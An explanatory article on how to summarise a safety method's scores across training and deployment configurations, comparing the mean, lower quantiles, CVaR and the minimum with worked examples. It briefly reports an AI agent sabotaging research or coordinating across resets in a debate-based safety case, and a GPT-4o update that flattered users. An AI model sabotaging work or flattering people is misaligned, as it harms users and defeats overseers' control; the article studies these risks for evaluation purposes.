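# Mean, quantile, CVaR or minimum: summarising a safety method's performance across configurations

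## Configurations, safety scores and four ways to summarise them

A safety method is a technique meant to make an AI system behave less harmfully, such as extra training that teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests, or a filter that screens its answers before a user sees them. Researchers usually judge a method by running the system on a set of test cases, often a few hundred harmful requests, and measuring the share it handles safely. This share is the safety score, which ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a safer system.

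A safety method's score also depends on the configuration, which includes how fast the model learns, how much randomness goes into its answers and what software surrounds it. The same method can turn out safe in some configurations and unsafe in others. A developer who tries twenty configurations gets twenty safety scores, but most readers want one figure. The usual candidates are the mean, a low quantile, the average of the worst few scores (conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a term from finance) and the minimum. Which of two methods looks safer can depend on the choice of summary.

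### What a configuration is

A configuration is one complete set of choices for everything that can vary when someone trains or runs a method, so changing any one setting produces a new configuration. Training settings include the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model's internal numbers), the batch size (how many examples go into a step) and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Settings for running the model include the temperature (how random the choice of each next word is), the operator's standing instructions to the model, and the scaffold (the code that gives the model tools and memory).

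A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one run, such as the order of the training examples or the random draws used to sample an answer, so one configuration gives different results under different seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to experiments on systems that learn from reward, uses laboratory rats to explain the difference between a configuration and a single run. An algorithm with its settings left open is like a species, the same algorithm with every setting fixed is like a subspecies, and each trained agent is like an individual animal, which still differs from its siblings.

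Papers use the word "configuration" differently. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four language models at every combination of four temperatures and five seeds, which it counts as 20 configurations. By the definitions above, these are four configurations with five seeds each.

### Three sources of spread

Differences between configurations can be very large. In an experiment from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), researchers trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one further epoch on Alpaca, a general-purpose collection of instructions and answers. The share of its answers to harmful requests that were highly harmful rose from 0.3% to 15.8% with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64, and to 46.4% with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 16. The two rates after training correspond to safety scores of 0.842 and 0.536 for the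 same model and data. This was ordinary fine-tuning, not a safety method, but safety training also requires choosing a learning rate and batch size. In *DataRx* (2026), the higher of two learning rates generally gave better accuracy on the task the model was being trained for, which is one reason developers may end up with the riskier settings.

Safety scores also vary with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on two harmless datasets, five times for each pairing, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another, giving safety scores of 0.27 and 0.18. The answers were sampled at temperature 0.7, so the gap reflects randomness in both training and answering. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared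 two seeds for each of three training recipes on Qwen3-8B. The rate of unsafe answers never differed by more than 0.023 between seeds, but the rate of refusing harmless requests that look harmful differed by up to 0.080. More seeds would probably have widened both ranges.

A safety score can also stay stable while the answers to individual prompts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Larsen sorted the answers to 876 harmful prompts into refusal, partial help and compliance. Averaged over the four models, the label changed between seeds for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 19.4% at temperature 1. Yet outright compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the answers there were less coherent.

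Whether variation across seeds is just noise depends on what the seed controls. A user who asks many questions gets answers generated with many different seeds, so an average over those seeds describes that user's experience fairly well. Training seeds are different because the developer ships one trained model. If four training seeds give 0.95 and the fifth gives 0.45, the average is 0.85, a score that none of the five models has. Anyone summarising safety has to decide whether to average over seeds first, which hides the 0.45, or to give each pair of configuration and seed its own entry. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) keep the runs separate and take the CVaR across them, though their data concern task performance, not safety.

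The last source of spread is measurement error from a finite set of test cases. A different few hundred prompts would have given a different score even if the model had stayed the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger population, which gives the standard error of a score s from n independent test cases:

standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n )

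Common safety test sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025). For a score of 0.95, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.022 with 100 prompts and 0.010 with 500, so the 95% margins are roughly ±0.04 and ±0.02. The formula is unreliable near the top of the scale, where a model that handles all 100 prompts safely gets a standard error of zero even though its score is still uncertain. The grader also adds error. In Larsen's data, the model Qwen 2.5 returned the same answer five times for 154 prompts, and the language model that labelled the answers gave different labels to the identical texts for 9 of those prompts.

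More data reduces some of this spread but not all of it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a test result into a part from sampled answers and a part from the choice of questions. Repeating each question shrinks only the part from sampled answers. In a case that Miller works out, with question difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, asking every question four times halves the variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. Reducing the rest requires new questions. Neither repeats nor new questions shrink the differences between configurations. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts temperature among these differences, because repeating tests within one design does not reduce its effect. The paper recommends varying such settings or reporting the sensitivity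 beside the score.

The relative size of the three sources is better known for task performance than for safety. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured them on five tasks, including image classification and the analysis of short texts. Resampling the data caused the most variance, about as much as a simple model of a finite test set predicts. The network's random starting values generally caused less than half as much, and the search for good settings caused about as much as the starting values. The result for settings compares only the best ones from complete searches of up to 200 trials each, and performance can vary much more between untuned settings.

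### The four summaries

Put the scores of n configurations in ascending order, s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, so that s₁ is the worst. Choose a tail fraction α, the share of worst configurations that the quantile and CVaR look at, for example 10%. Let k be αn, rounded up to a whole number. If all configurations count equally, the summaries are:

- mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- lower quantile = sₖ
- CVaR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k
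- minimum = s₁

The lower quantile is the score that all but the worst fraction α of configurations reach. In finance it is called value at risk. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) contrasts it with CVaR, which the paper calls expected shortfall. Value at risk is a portfolio's smallest loss in the worst 10% of cases, and CVaR is its expected loss in those cases. For safety scores, where low is bad, the quantile is the best score among the worst k configurations, CVaR is the average of those k scores and the minimum is the lowest of them.

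The minimum therefore never exceeds CVaR, and CVaR never exceeds the quantile or the mean. The quantile can be above or below the mean. At α = 100%, CVaR equals the mean. At k = 1, the quantile, CVaR and the minimum are equal, which at α = 10% happens whenever there are ten configurations or fewer.

Acerbi and Tasche round αn down and remark that any nearby rounding works for large samples. The choice of rounding does matter for small samples. With five configurations and α = 10%, αn is 0.5, so rounding down would leave no configurations in the tail.

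Configurations rarely see equal use, since most people keep the default settings. The exposure weight wᵢ of a configuration is the share of real use that falls on it, and the weights add up to 1. With the scores still in ascending order, let k now be the first position at which w₁ + … + wₖ reaches α. The summaries become:

- mean = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ
- lower quantile = sₖ
- CVaR = [ w₁s₁ + … + wₖ₋₁sₖ₋₁ + (α − w₁ − … − wₖ₋₁) sₖ ] / α
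- minimum = s₁, whatever its weight

*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of CVaR in planning algorithms. The bracket before sₖ counts only the part of configuration k's weight needed to bring the tail's total weight to α. Suppose that 4% of use falls on a configuration with a score of 0.40, 10% on one with 0.70 and 86% on one with 0.98. At α = 10%, the tail includes all of the 4% and then 6% from the next configuration, so CVaR is (0.04 × 0.40 + 0.06 × 0.70) / 0.10 = 0.58. The mean is 0.929, the quantile 0.70 and the minimum 0.40. When the weights are equal and αn is a whole number, the formula gives the plain average of the k lowest scores. When αn is not whole, k is rounded up, so the plain average counts configuration k in full and can be somewhat higher than CVaR.

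### Three methods, four orders

Three hypothetical methods are each scored on the same 20 equally weighted configurations. Method A scores 0.99 in 18 of them and 0.40 in 2. Method B scores 0.92 in all 20. Method C scores 0.97 in 19 and 0 in 1. With α = 10%, k is 2, so the quantile is the second-lowest score and CVaR is the average of the two lowest.

| Summary | Method A | Method B | Method C | Order, safest first |
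|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.931 | 0.92 | 0.9215 | A, C, B |
| Lower quantile | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.97 | C, B, A |
| CVaR | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.485 | B, C, A |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0 | B, A, C |

Each summary ranks the methods in a different order. Method A has the best mean because 18 very good configurations outweigh two in which it fails on most test cases. Method C has the best quantile because the quantile is the second-lowest score, which would be 0.97 whether C's one failing configuration scored 0, as it does, or 0.96. CVaR averages that failure with a good score, which puts C ahead of A but far behind B. The minimum uses only each method's lowest score and puts C last.

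The example treats the scores as exact. With 500 test prompts, the standard error of a single score of 0.92 is about 0.012, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst means. Averaging over 20 configurations and giving every method the same prompts would reduce the error, but B and C would still be hard to tell apart by their means in a real study. The gaps in the lower rows of the table are many times larger.

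Exactly 10% of Method A's configurations are bad, so its quantile at α = 10% is sensitive to small changes in α and to how the quantile is defined. Raising α to 11% raises k to 3 and the quantile from 0.40 to 0.99, while CVaR by the weighted formula rises only from 0.40 to 0.45. At α = 10%, Acerbi and Tasche's definition of the quantile for a full distribution gives 0.99, although their estimate from a sample gives 0.40.

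Tied scores can also distort CVaR. Chan and colleagues define CVaR as the average of all scores at or below the quantile, which causes no problem when no two scores are equal. In method C, all 20 scores lie at or below the quantile of 0.97, so this definition gives the overall mean of 0.9215 instead of 0.485, and C moves ahead of B. As Acerbi and Tasche explained, this happens because, with ties, the scores at or below the quantile can make up much more than the worst 10%. Many configurations of a good method may share a score of exactly 1, so anyone who publishes a CVaR for safety scores should also give the formula.

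### Safety claims

Developers often try many configurations and keep the one with the best score. Part of that score is tuning luck, meaning that the configuration won partly by chance. Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias and point out that even when configurations are equally good, the highest measured score tends to rise with the number tried.

A safety claim covers a set of configurations that nobody has tested in full. "Method B scored 0.92 in these 20 configurations" only records measurements, whereas "Method B stays above 0.90 under any settings our customers choose" is a safety claim, because customers will choose settings outside the 20. The claim needs a reference set, which is the set of configurations that the summary covers, and people disagree about which configurations belong in it.

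Patterson and colleagues give an example that shows how far tests can support such a statement. A researcher wants to know whether a certain learning rule always diverges on a given problem, meaning that its estimates grow without limit. The rule diverges in repeated runs with one parameter set to 0.9, but adding more seeds wouldn't show whether it also diverges at 0.1 or 0.99. Testing many closely spaced values would make the general statement more credible, but without a proof, some untested value could still be a counterexample. The same is true of claims that a method is safe across its settings. Fraser and colleagues ask evaluators to test every generation setting that a user can reach, including extreme combinations, and they themselves tested two temperatures, 0 and 0.7. A claim about the temperatures in between would rest on those two results and the assumption that nothing unusual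 happens there.

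## The case for the mean

Method A has the highest mean of the three hypothetical methods, even though it fails in two configurations. Ranking it first can still be correct, because a mean with the right weights measures how much harm to expect from a method.

### Expected harm

Suppose that a system receives N harmful requests, that the exposure weights give the share arriving under each configuration, and that every unsafe answer does the same amount of harm, h. Then:

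expected harm = hN × [ w₁(1 − s₁) + … + wₙ(1 − sₙ) ] = hN × (1 − weighted mean)

Since h and N do not depend on the method, the method with the higher weighted mean results in less expected harm. Choosing by the quantile, CVaR or minimum does not guarantee this. The derivation assumes that harm is proportional to the share of unsafe answers and that the weights match how harmful requests are spread across settings. Harmful requests may fall on different settings from ordinary ones, because people who want dangerous help have a reason to look for settings that provide it.

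If the settings where method A fails account for a share w of use, A's weighted mean is 0.99 − 0.59w. Method B scores 0.92 everywhere, so A has the higher mean when w is below 0.07 / 0.59, or about 11.9%.

| Share of use on A's failing settings | A's weighted mean | A's unsafe answers per 100,000 harmful requests | B's unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.984 | 1,590 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 0.931 | 6,900 | 8,000 |
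| 30% | 0.813 | 18,700 | 8,000 |

At a share of 1%, choosing B means about five times as many unsafe answers, but the minimum would still rank B first. Even if only one request in a million reached A's failing settings, the minimum would rank a method that scores 0.41 everywhere above A. The economist John Harsanyi made a similar objection to John Rawls's theory of justice in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He argued that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, leads to absurd decisions and that people should maximise expected utility instead.

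People often distrust averages because some unsafe answers are much worse than others. Defenders of the mean reply that each test case should count in proportion to the harm a failure would do. Switching to the minimum does not solve the problem if the scores are unweighted, because a configuration that fails on 60 insulting jokes still scores the same as one that fails on 60 requests for weapons.

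Severity weights may change little in practice. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) weighted test items on construction rules by severity, with 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for everything else. The weights changed the error rate by about 4%, although they could have changed it by about 17%, because errors were only slightly more common on the life-safety items. A scale from 1 to 3 is also narrow. An answer that helps someone build a weapon may do thousands of times more harm than a rude one, and if the weights reflected this difference, a few test cases would determine the score.

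Taking an unweighted mean is also a choice of weights, because the result depends on which units count equally. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), a model that flags unsafe steps by AI agents had an F1 score of 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every interaction did. (F1 combines the share of flagged steps that were unsafe with the share of unsafe steps that the model flagged.) Harmful interactions averaged 7.29 steps and benign ones 1.65, so harmful ones made up 37% of interactions but 72% of steps.

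### Unknown and shifting weights

Even if nobody knows the weights, a rough estimate may be enough to choose between A and B. A developer needs to know only whether the failing settings account for more or less than 11.9% of use.

Defaults make each setting's weight easier to estimate. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding tool, Claude Code, from high to medium. Most users stayed on medium even after the company added notices about the setting, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Fortune (2026) reported that subscribers to the Pro versions of two related products could not change the default at all, so the default had a weight of 100% for them.

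A developer can also sample real use directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. They forecast the new model's rate of misbehaviour from the share of these answers that showed it. Because the sample is uniform, each kind of conversation counts in proportion to how often it occurs, and its weight doesn't have to be estimated separately. Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and were generally within a factor of two to five of each other.

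The largest error for the newest model, GPT-5.4, was a factor of 21, and it came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Even with a perfect simulation, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of up to about a factor of 2.5. An error of that size in a weight could reverse the order of A and B. If the developer expects 5% of use to fall on A's failing settings and the true share is 12.5%, A's mean drops from about 0.96 to 0.916, just below B's. Williams and colleagues also left out traffic from the API, which outside developers use to build their own products, often with their own settings, so weights are hardest to obtain where configurations vary most.

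Weights can also change suddenly. In August 2025, a bug sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. A routine change in how traffic was distributed then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The bug affected the quality of answers, not their safety, but the same change in the weight of A's failing settings would lower A's mean from 0.985 to 0.896 and put it behind B.

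A defender of the mean can answer that harm accumulates over months rather than hours. Even if the share had stayed at 16% for the six days between the traffic change and the first fix, and at 0.8% for the rest of a 30-day month, the monthly share would have been 3.8%, which still favours A. But the average doesn't show how unevenly the harm falls. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse month than others.

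Unknown weights are a manageable problem for a consumer product with one default configuration and plenty of past traffic. They are a serious problem when customers choose their own settings or attackers search for a setting that fails, because past traffic is then a poor guide to the weights.

### Settings that the developer chooses

The developer chooses the learning rate, usually once and before anyone uses the system, so exposure weights from past traffic can't describe that choice as they might describe users' choice of temperature. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) proposed solving this problem for systems that learn from reward by treating the way the settings are chosen as part of the method.

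They call an algorithm complete on a task if it needs no input except basic information about the task, such as the number of possible actions. Most algorithms are incomplete, because someone has to supply a learning rate and other settings. One way to complete an algorithm is to specify a probability distribution for each setting. Every run then draws new settings and a new seed, and the average over many runs measures how well the algorithm does for someone who knows only its definition.

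The usual practice is to tune first, then report several runs with the best settings. Jordan and colleagues object that this ignores the effort spent on tuning. In their extreme example, every parameter of the final system counts as a setting of the algorithm. Tuning then does all the learning, and the algorithm looks optimal although it has learned nothing itself.

One study ran 11 complete algorithms 10,000 times on each of 15 simple tasks, none of which measured safety. With good settings, all the algorithms came close to the best possible performance. They differed in how often they did well and how often they diverged, and divergent runs pulled down the average. Each algorithm's overall score was a weighted mean across tasks, with weights from a game in which an opponent picks the tasks that hurt the algorithm most. Sarsa(λ) scored 0.083 with a randomly drawn step size and 0.462 with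 a technique that adjusts the step size during learning.

The same approach works for a safety method. If Method A's instructions are to pick one of the 20 configurations at random, its score is 0.931. If they include a test that reliably rejects the two bad configurations, its score is 0.99, but running the test takes extra resources. If a method works only with lucky tuning, the failed attempts lower its average.

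The result depends on the distribution the evaluator chooses, since a wide enough range of learning rates would make almost any method look bad. Jordan and colleagues therefore limit their claims to their own algorithm definitions. For a safety method, the fairest distribution is probably whatever its developers recommend. If they give no instructions, the evaluator must guess what a typical user would try.

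### Low stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) described when average performance is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average behaviour over long periods counts.

To make this precise, he considers an AI system that produces T outputs in sequence. Uₜ(y) is the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend, at every later step. Two quantities describe the stakes:

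- ρ is an upper limit on how much Uₜ can differ between any two outputs at one step.
- k is the latency: the developer can train the system on everything up to step t before it acts at step t + k.

The goal is for total utility over T decisions to be at most a constant times ρk√T below an aligned system's. The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining catches up, and the limit is only useful if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. If the constant, ρ and k are all 1, the limit is 100 units for 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision, and 1,000 units for a million decisions, or 0.001 per decision.

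The argument is simplest when k = 1. Let yₜ be the system's actual output and yₜ* an aligned system's output. Uₜ(yₜ) already assumes good behaviour from the next step on, so it equals Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*). The total loss therefore splits into one term for each step:

total loss = sum over t of [ Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ) ]

Each term is at most ρ, and the terms tend to shrink as the system trains on its own mistakes. For convex loss functions, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, a standard theorem limits the sum to the order of √T. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect a similar result for them. He also assumes at first that the developer can measure utility perfectly.

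In Christiano's argument, average performance is enough because the developer keeps retraining on whatever inputs the system meets. A mean calculated once before release doesn't have that protection. The argument is also about decisions, not configurations, but it suggests that for a bad configuration to be tolerable, each failure must do limited damage and the developer must be able to notice and fix the problem before the damage adds up.

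Suppose a product receives 100,000 harmful requests a day, 1% of them under A's failing settings. Those settings produce 600 unsafe answers a day, or 2,400 if the developer takes four days to find and fix the problem. The configuration is low-stakes if the answers are insulting jokes, but not if one of them could help someone release a pathogen. A model whose weights anyone can download is not low-stakes either, because the developer cannot retrain other people's copies.

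In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre, which the developer resets after a fixed period, such as 12 hours. Sabotaging a research paper would take at least Z bad actions, so if the agent's error rate is low enough, sabotage is very unlikely to succeed within one period. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can do great harm, or if the agent can coordinate its actions across resets.

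Variation between configurations can make the argument fail in another way. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each period, its average error rate is 0.1% and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors are independent and equally likely in every period, the chance of ten or more in one period is roughly one in ten million. But the average would also be 0.1% if 1% of periods used a configuration with a 10% error rate and the rest had no errors. Each of those periods would contain about 100 bad actions, more than enough for sabotage. An average error rate therefore supports this kind of safety case only if it holds within every configuration that might run for a whole period.

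A system can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. Christiano points out that a situation can get worse through a thousand small changes if people do not understand any of them.

### Harm that jumps below a threshold

The derivation of expected harm assumed that a fall in the safety score from 0.99 to 0.89 does as much damage as a fall from 0.50 to 0.40. This may be false, because a system that occasionally gives a dangerous answer may be of little use to an attacker who needs twenty correct answers in a row, while one that usually complies could provide all twenty.

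A defender of the mean can include the jump in the score and average harm instead of safety. Let the harm of a configuration be 1 − s, plus a penalty P if s is below 0.5. Method A then does less expected harm than B only if its failing settings account for less than 0.07 / (0.59 + P) of use. With no penalty, this threshold is the same 11.9% as before. It falls to 1.3% with a penalty of 5 and to 0.14% with a penalty of 50.

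In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from safety benchmarks. They changed each item in four ways, such as its wording or framing, and also placed it in a simulated task for an AI agent. Their dashboard can average all the results or calculate a nonlinear score by averaging only the lowest result for each item. The nonlinear option lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points out of 100 and sometimes changed their ranking. Part of the drop is probably noise, since the lowest of several uncertain results tends to be low by chance, and only 83% of the changed items in a blind-checked sample still tested the original harm.

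A nonlinear score therefore resolves the objection in principle, but someone has to choose the penalty. In the example, the choice between A and B depends on that penalty, so two developers with the same test results could defend opposite conclusions.

Very rare, very harmful failures are a further difficulty because a sample may contain none of them. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. If that failure does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, it contributes ten times as much expected harm. For future work, they suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting the weights. This would not help with failures caused by new abilities that old conversations never elicit.

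### One setting for every user

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Within two days, the update was the default in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had generally looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Its release process included no test for flattery, so even the minimum of its existing scores would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI began to reverse the update on April 28, which limited the harm, though a few days of bad advice can have lasting effects on a vulnerable person.

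A shared default also changes the distribution of harm without changing the mean. Suppose Method A's configurations vary between users, and 10% of harmful requests always reach failing settings. Every 100,000 harmful requests then produce about 6,900 unsafe answers. If the developer instead ships one configuration to everyone, with a 10% chance that it is a failing one, the same 100,000 requests have a 90% chance of producing about 1,000 unsafe answers and a 10% chance of producing about 60,000. The expected number is 6,900 in both cases.

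Someone who cares only about the total number of unsafe answers can be indifferent between the two cases. Whether this is reasonable may depend on whom the system acts for. In a 2020 talk at the Global Priorities Institute, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma contrasted systems that act for individual users with systems that act for a company or regulator controlling many of them, and called both options undesirable. A company that makes many separate choices can expect good and bad luck to even out, which favours the mean, but choosing one default for all its users is a single gamble.

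Defenders of the mean can again treat harm as nonlinear, but this time they have to apply the function to total harm. If harm grows with the square of the number of unsafe answers, perhaps because a sudden wave overwhelms the people who deal with the consequences, A's expected harm is about 7.6 times as high with a shared default as with settings that vary between users. It is lower than B's when settings vary and more than five times B's when everyone shares one. A's scores and weights are the same in both cases, so no function of each configuration's own score can distinguish the two. Expected harm still works as a standard, but calculating it requires knowing which failures happen together, which a weighted mean of safety scores doesn't show.

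## The case for tail summaries: lower quantiles and CVaR

To calculate expected harm, a developer needs to know the exposure weights, how harm grows with the number of unsafe answers, and which failures happen together. Without any of this information, the developer can still make a useful statement about the low end of the scores, such as "at least 95% of configurations score 0.90 or higher". This is a claim about the lower quantile at a tail fraction of 5%.

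### A bound that holds for most configurations

Customers can understand such a claim without knowing any statistics, and one outlier rarely changes it. Suppose a server crashes during one of Method B's 20 tests, so every answer in that test counts as unsafe. With α = 10%, the mean falls from 0.92 to 0.874, CVaR to 0.46 and the minimum to 0. The quantile stays at 0.92 because it is the second-lowest score.

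The tested configurations are usually a small sample from a much larger reference set, and the quantile of the sample may be higher than the quantile of the whole set. A tolerance bound allows for this. It is a score that at least a stated share of configurations reach, asserted with a stated confidence. The simplest one is the lowest score in a random sample, and it works for any distribution of scores:

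1. Let q be the 5th percentile of the reference set, meaning the highest score that at least 95% of configurations reach. No more than 95% of configurations score above q.
2. The lowest score in the sample is above q only if every configuration in the sample scores above q.
3. With n independent random draws, the probability of this is at most 0.95ⁿ.
4. For n = 58, 0.95ⁿ is 0.051. For n = 59, it is 0.0485, which is below 5%.

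In at least 95% of random samples of 59 configurations, the lowest score is at or below the 5th percentile of all configurations. If the lowest of 59 scores is 0.91, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of configurations score 0.91 or higher. The other 5% could have any score, including 0.

The configurations have to be drawn at random, so a hand-picked grid or a set that survived tuning doesn't qualify. If the developer draws them in proportion to their exposure weights, the claim covers 95% of use instead of 95% of configurations. Because the bound is the lowest of 59 scores, a single crashed server would make it uselessly low. With 93 configurations, the developer can use the second-lowest score and keep the same guarantee.

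Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which have an upper end as well as a lower one. They trained 50 agents with DQN, a widely used learning algorithm, on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must climb a steep hill. At each point in training, they plotted a range that should contain 90% of all the agents DQN could produce, with a 5% chance of error. To find the range, they take an upper and a lower percentile of the sample and widen them using the binomial distribution, applying the reasoning behind the 59-run rule to both ends. As the number of runs grows, a tolerance interval approaches the true spread between agents, whereas the width of a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero.

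Patterson and colleagues measured task performance, but the same calculation applies to safety scores. If we draw 50 configurations at random, we can be about 97% confident that at least 90% of the configurations we drew from score at least as high as the second-lowest of the 50.

### Severity and combination

The quantile is as insensitive to real failures as it was to the crashed server. Method C scores 0 in one configuration, yet its quantile is 0.97. Acerbi and Tasche point out that two portfolios can have the same value at risk and very different losses beyond it. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, similarly criticises engineering requirements that must hold with a probability of, say, 99%, because they do not distinguish an inconvenience from a disaster in the remaining 1% of cases.

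A quantile can also miss risk that appears only when systems operate together. Suppose two independent systems each have a 4% chance of failing, and each failure counts as a loss of 1. At a tail fraction of 5%, each system's value at risk is zero, because its chance of failing is below 5%. But the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the pair's value at risk is 1, even though the separate values add up to zero.

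This creates a loophole for a developer whose product has many components. If the product has 20 independent components and each has a 4% chance of failing, every component passes a test at the 5% level, but the chance that at least one fails is about 56%. Testing the whole product would reveal the problem, but safety teams often evaluate components separately and then have to combine the results.

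Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, note that value at risk behaves well when losses are normally distributed. Safety scores probably aren't normally distributed if most configurations are good and a few fail badly.

### The formula for CVaR

Unlike the quantile, CVaR accounts for the severity of failures. If Method C's failing configuration scored 0.96 instead of 0, its quantile would still be 0.97, but its CVaR would rise from 0.485 to 0.965.

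Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to calculate CVaR without finding the quantile first. They wrote the formula for losses, where high values are bad. For n equally weighted safety scores, it becomes:

CVaR = the maximum over c of [ c − ( max(0, c − s₁) + … + max(0, c − sₙ) ) / (αn) ]

One can think of c as a pass mark. Raising it by a small amount adds that amount to the first term but also increases the shortfall of every configuration below the mark. These effects balance when a share α of configurations is below the mark, so the best c is the α-quantile.

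For Method C with α = 10%, αn is 2. A pass mark of 0.90 gives 0.90 − 0.90/2 = 0.45. A pass mark of 0.97 gives 0.97 − 0.97/2 = 0.485, which is the maximum. At a pass mark of 1, the other 19 configurations also fall short by 0.03 each, so the total shortfall is 1.57 and the result drops to 1 − 1.57/2 = 0.215.

The formula also shows why Method A's quantile is so unstable. Two of its configurations score 0.40 and the rest score 0.99. Every pass mark from 0.40 to 0.99 gives the same maximum of 0.40, so different definitions of the quantile can give either end of that range, while CVaR stays at 0.40. Rockafellar observes that this is common in optimisation, where the best value usually changes more smoothly than the choice that achieves it.

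The formula was mainly meant to make CVaR easier to optimise. An investor can search for the best portfolio and the best c at the same time, and with a finite set of scenarios, linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can often solve the problem. The 1999 paper assumed that the distribution of losses had no jumps, which is never true of a finite list of scores. Rockafellar and Uryasev later removed this assumption in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

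### Coherence

In the late 1990s, Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed a set of conditions that any sensible measure of financial risk should meet. A measure that meets them is coherent. Acerbi and Tasche list four conditions, which can be restated for safety by letting the loss in each configuration be the number of unsafe answers:

- **Monotonicity:** if one method never has a larger loss than another in any configuration, its risk is no higher.
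- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two systems together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a fixed loss to every configuration raises the risk by that amount.

CVaR meets all four conditions, but the quantile fails the second, subadditivity, as the two systems with a 4% chance of failure show. Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof that CVaR is subadditive for a finite sample. In the k configurations where the combined loss of two systems is largest, the first system's total loss can't exceed its total loss in its own k worst configurations, and the same is true of the second system. Adding the two inequalities and dividing by k gives the result. The proof depends on averaging exactly k configurations, which is why CVaR can lose subadditivity under the simpler definition that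 averages all scores at or below the quantile.

At the 5% level, each of the two systems has a CVaR loss of 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, so the pair's CVaR loss is at most 1.6. It is about 1.03 if the failures are independent, and 1.6 if both systems always fail together, perhaps because they share a faulty filter. The sum is an upper limit in either case, so a developer can bound the pair's loss without knowing which failures happen together. This partly solves the problem that correlated failures posed for the mean, although the limit may be much too cautious.

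The mean and the minimum are coherent too, so requiring coherence rules out only the quantile among the four summaries. But Rockafellar calls the mean feeble, because good outcomes can cancel out bad ones, and the worst case severely conservative.

It also rules out the common practice of subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. Suppose one method scores 0.5 in every configuration, while another scores 0.5 in half of them and 1 in the other half. The second method is never worse, but its good results increase the spread. Its mean is 0.75 and its standard deviation is 0.25, so its mean minus two standard deviations is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the first method.

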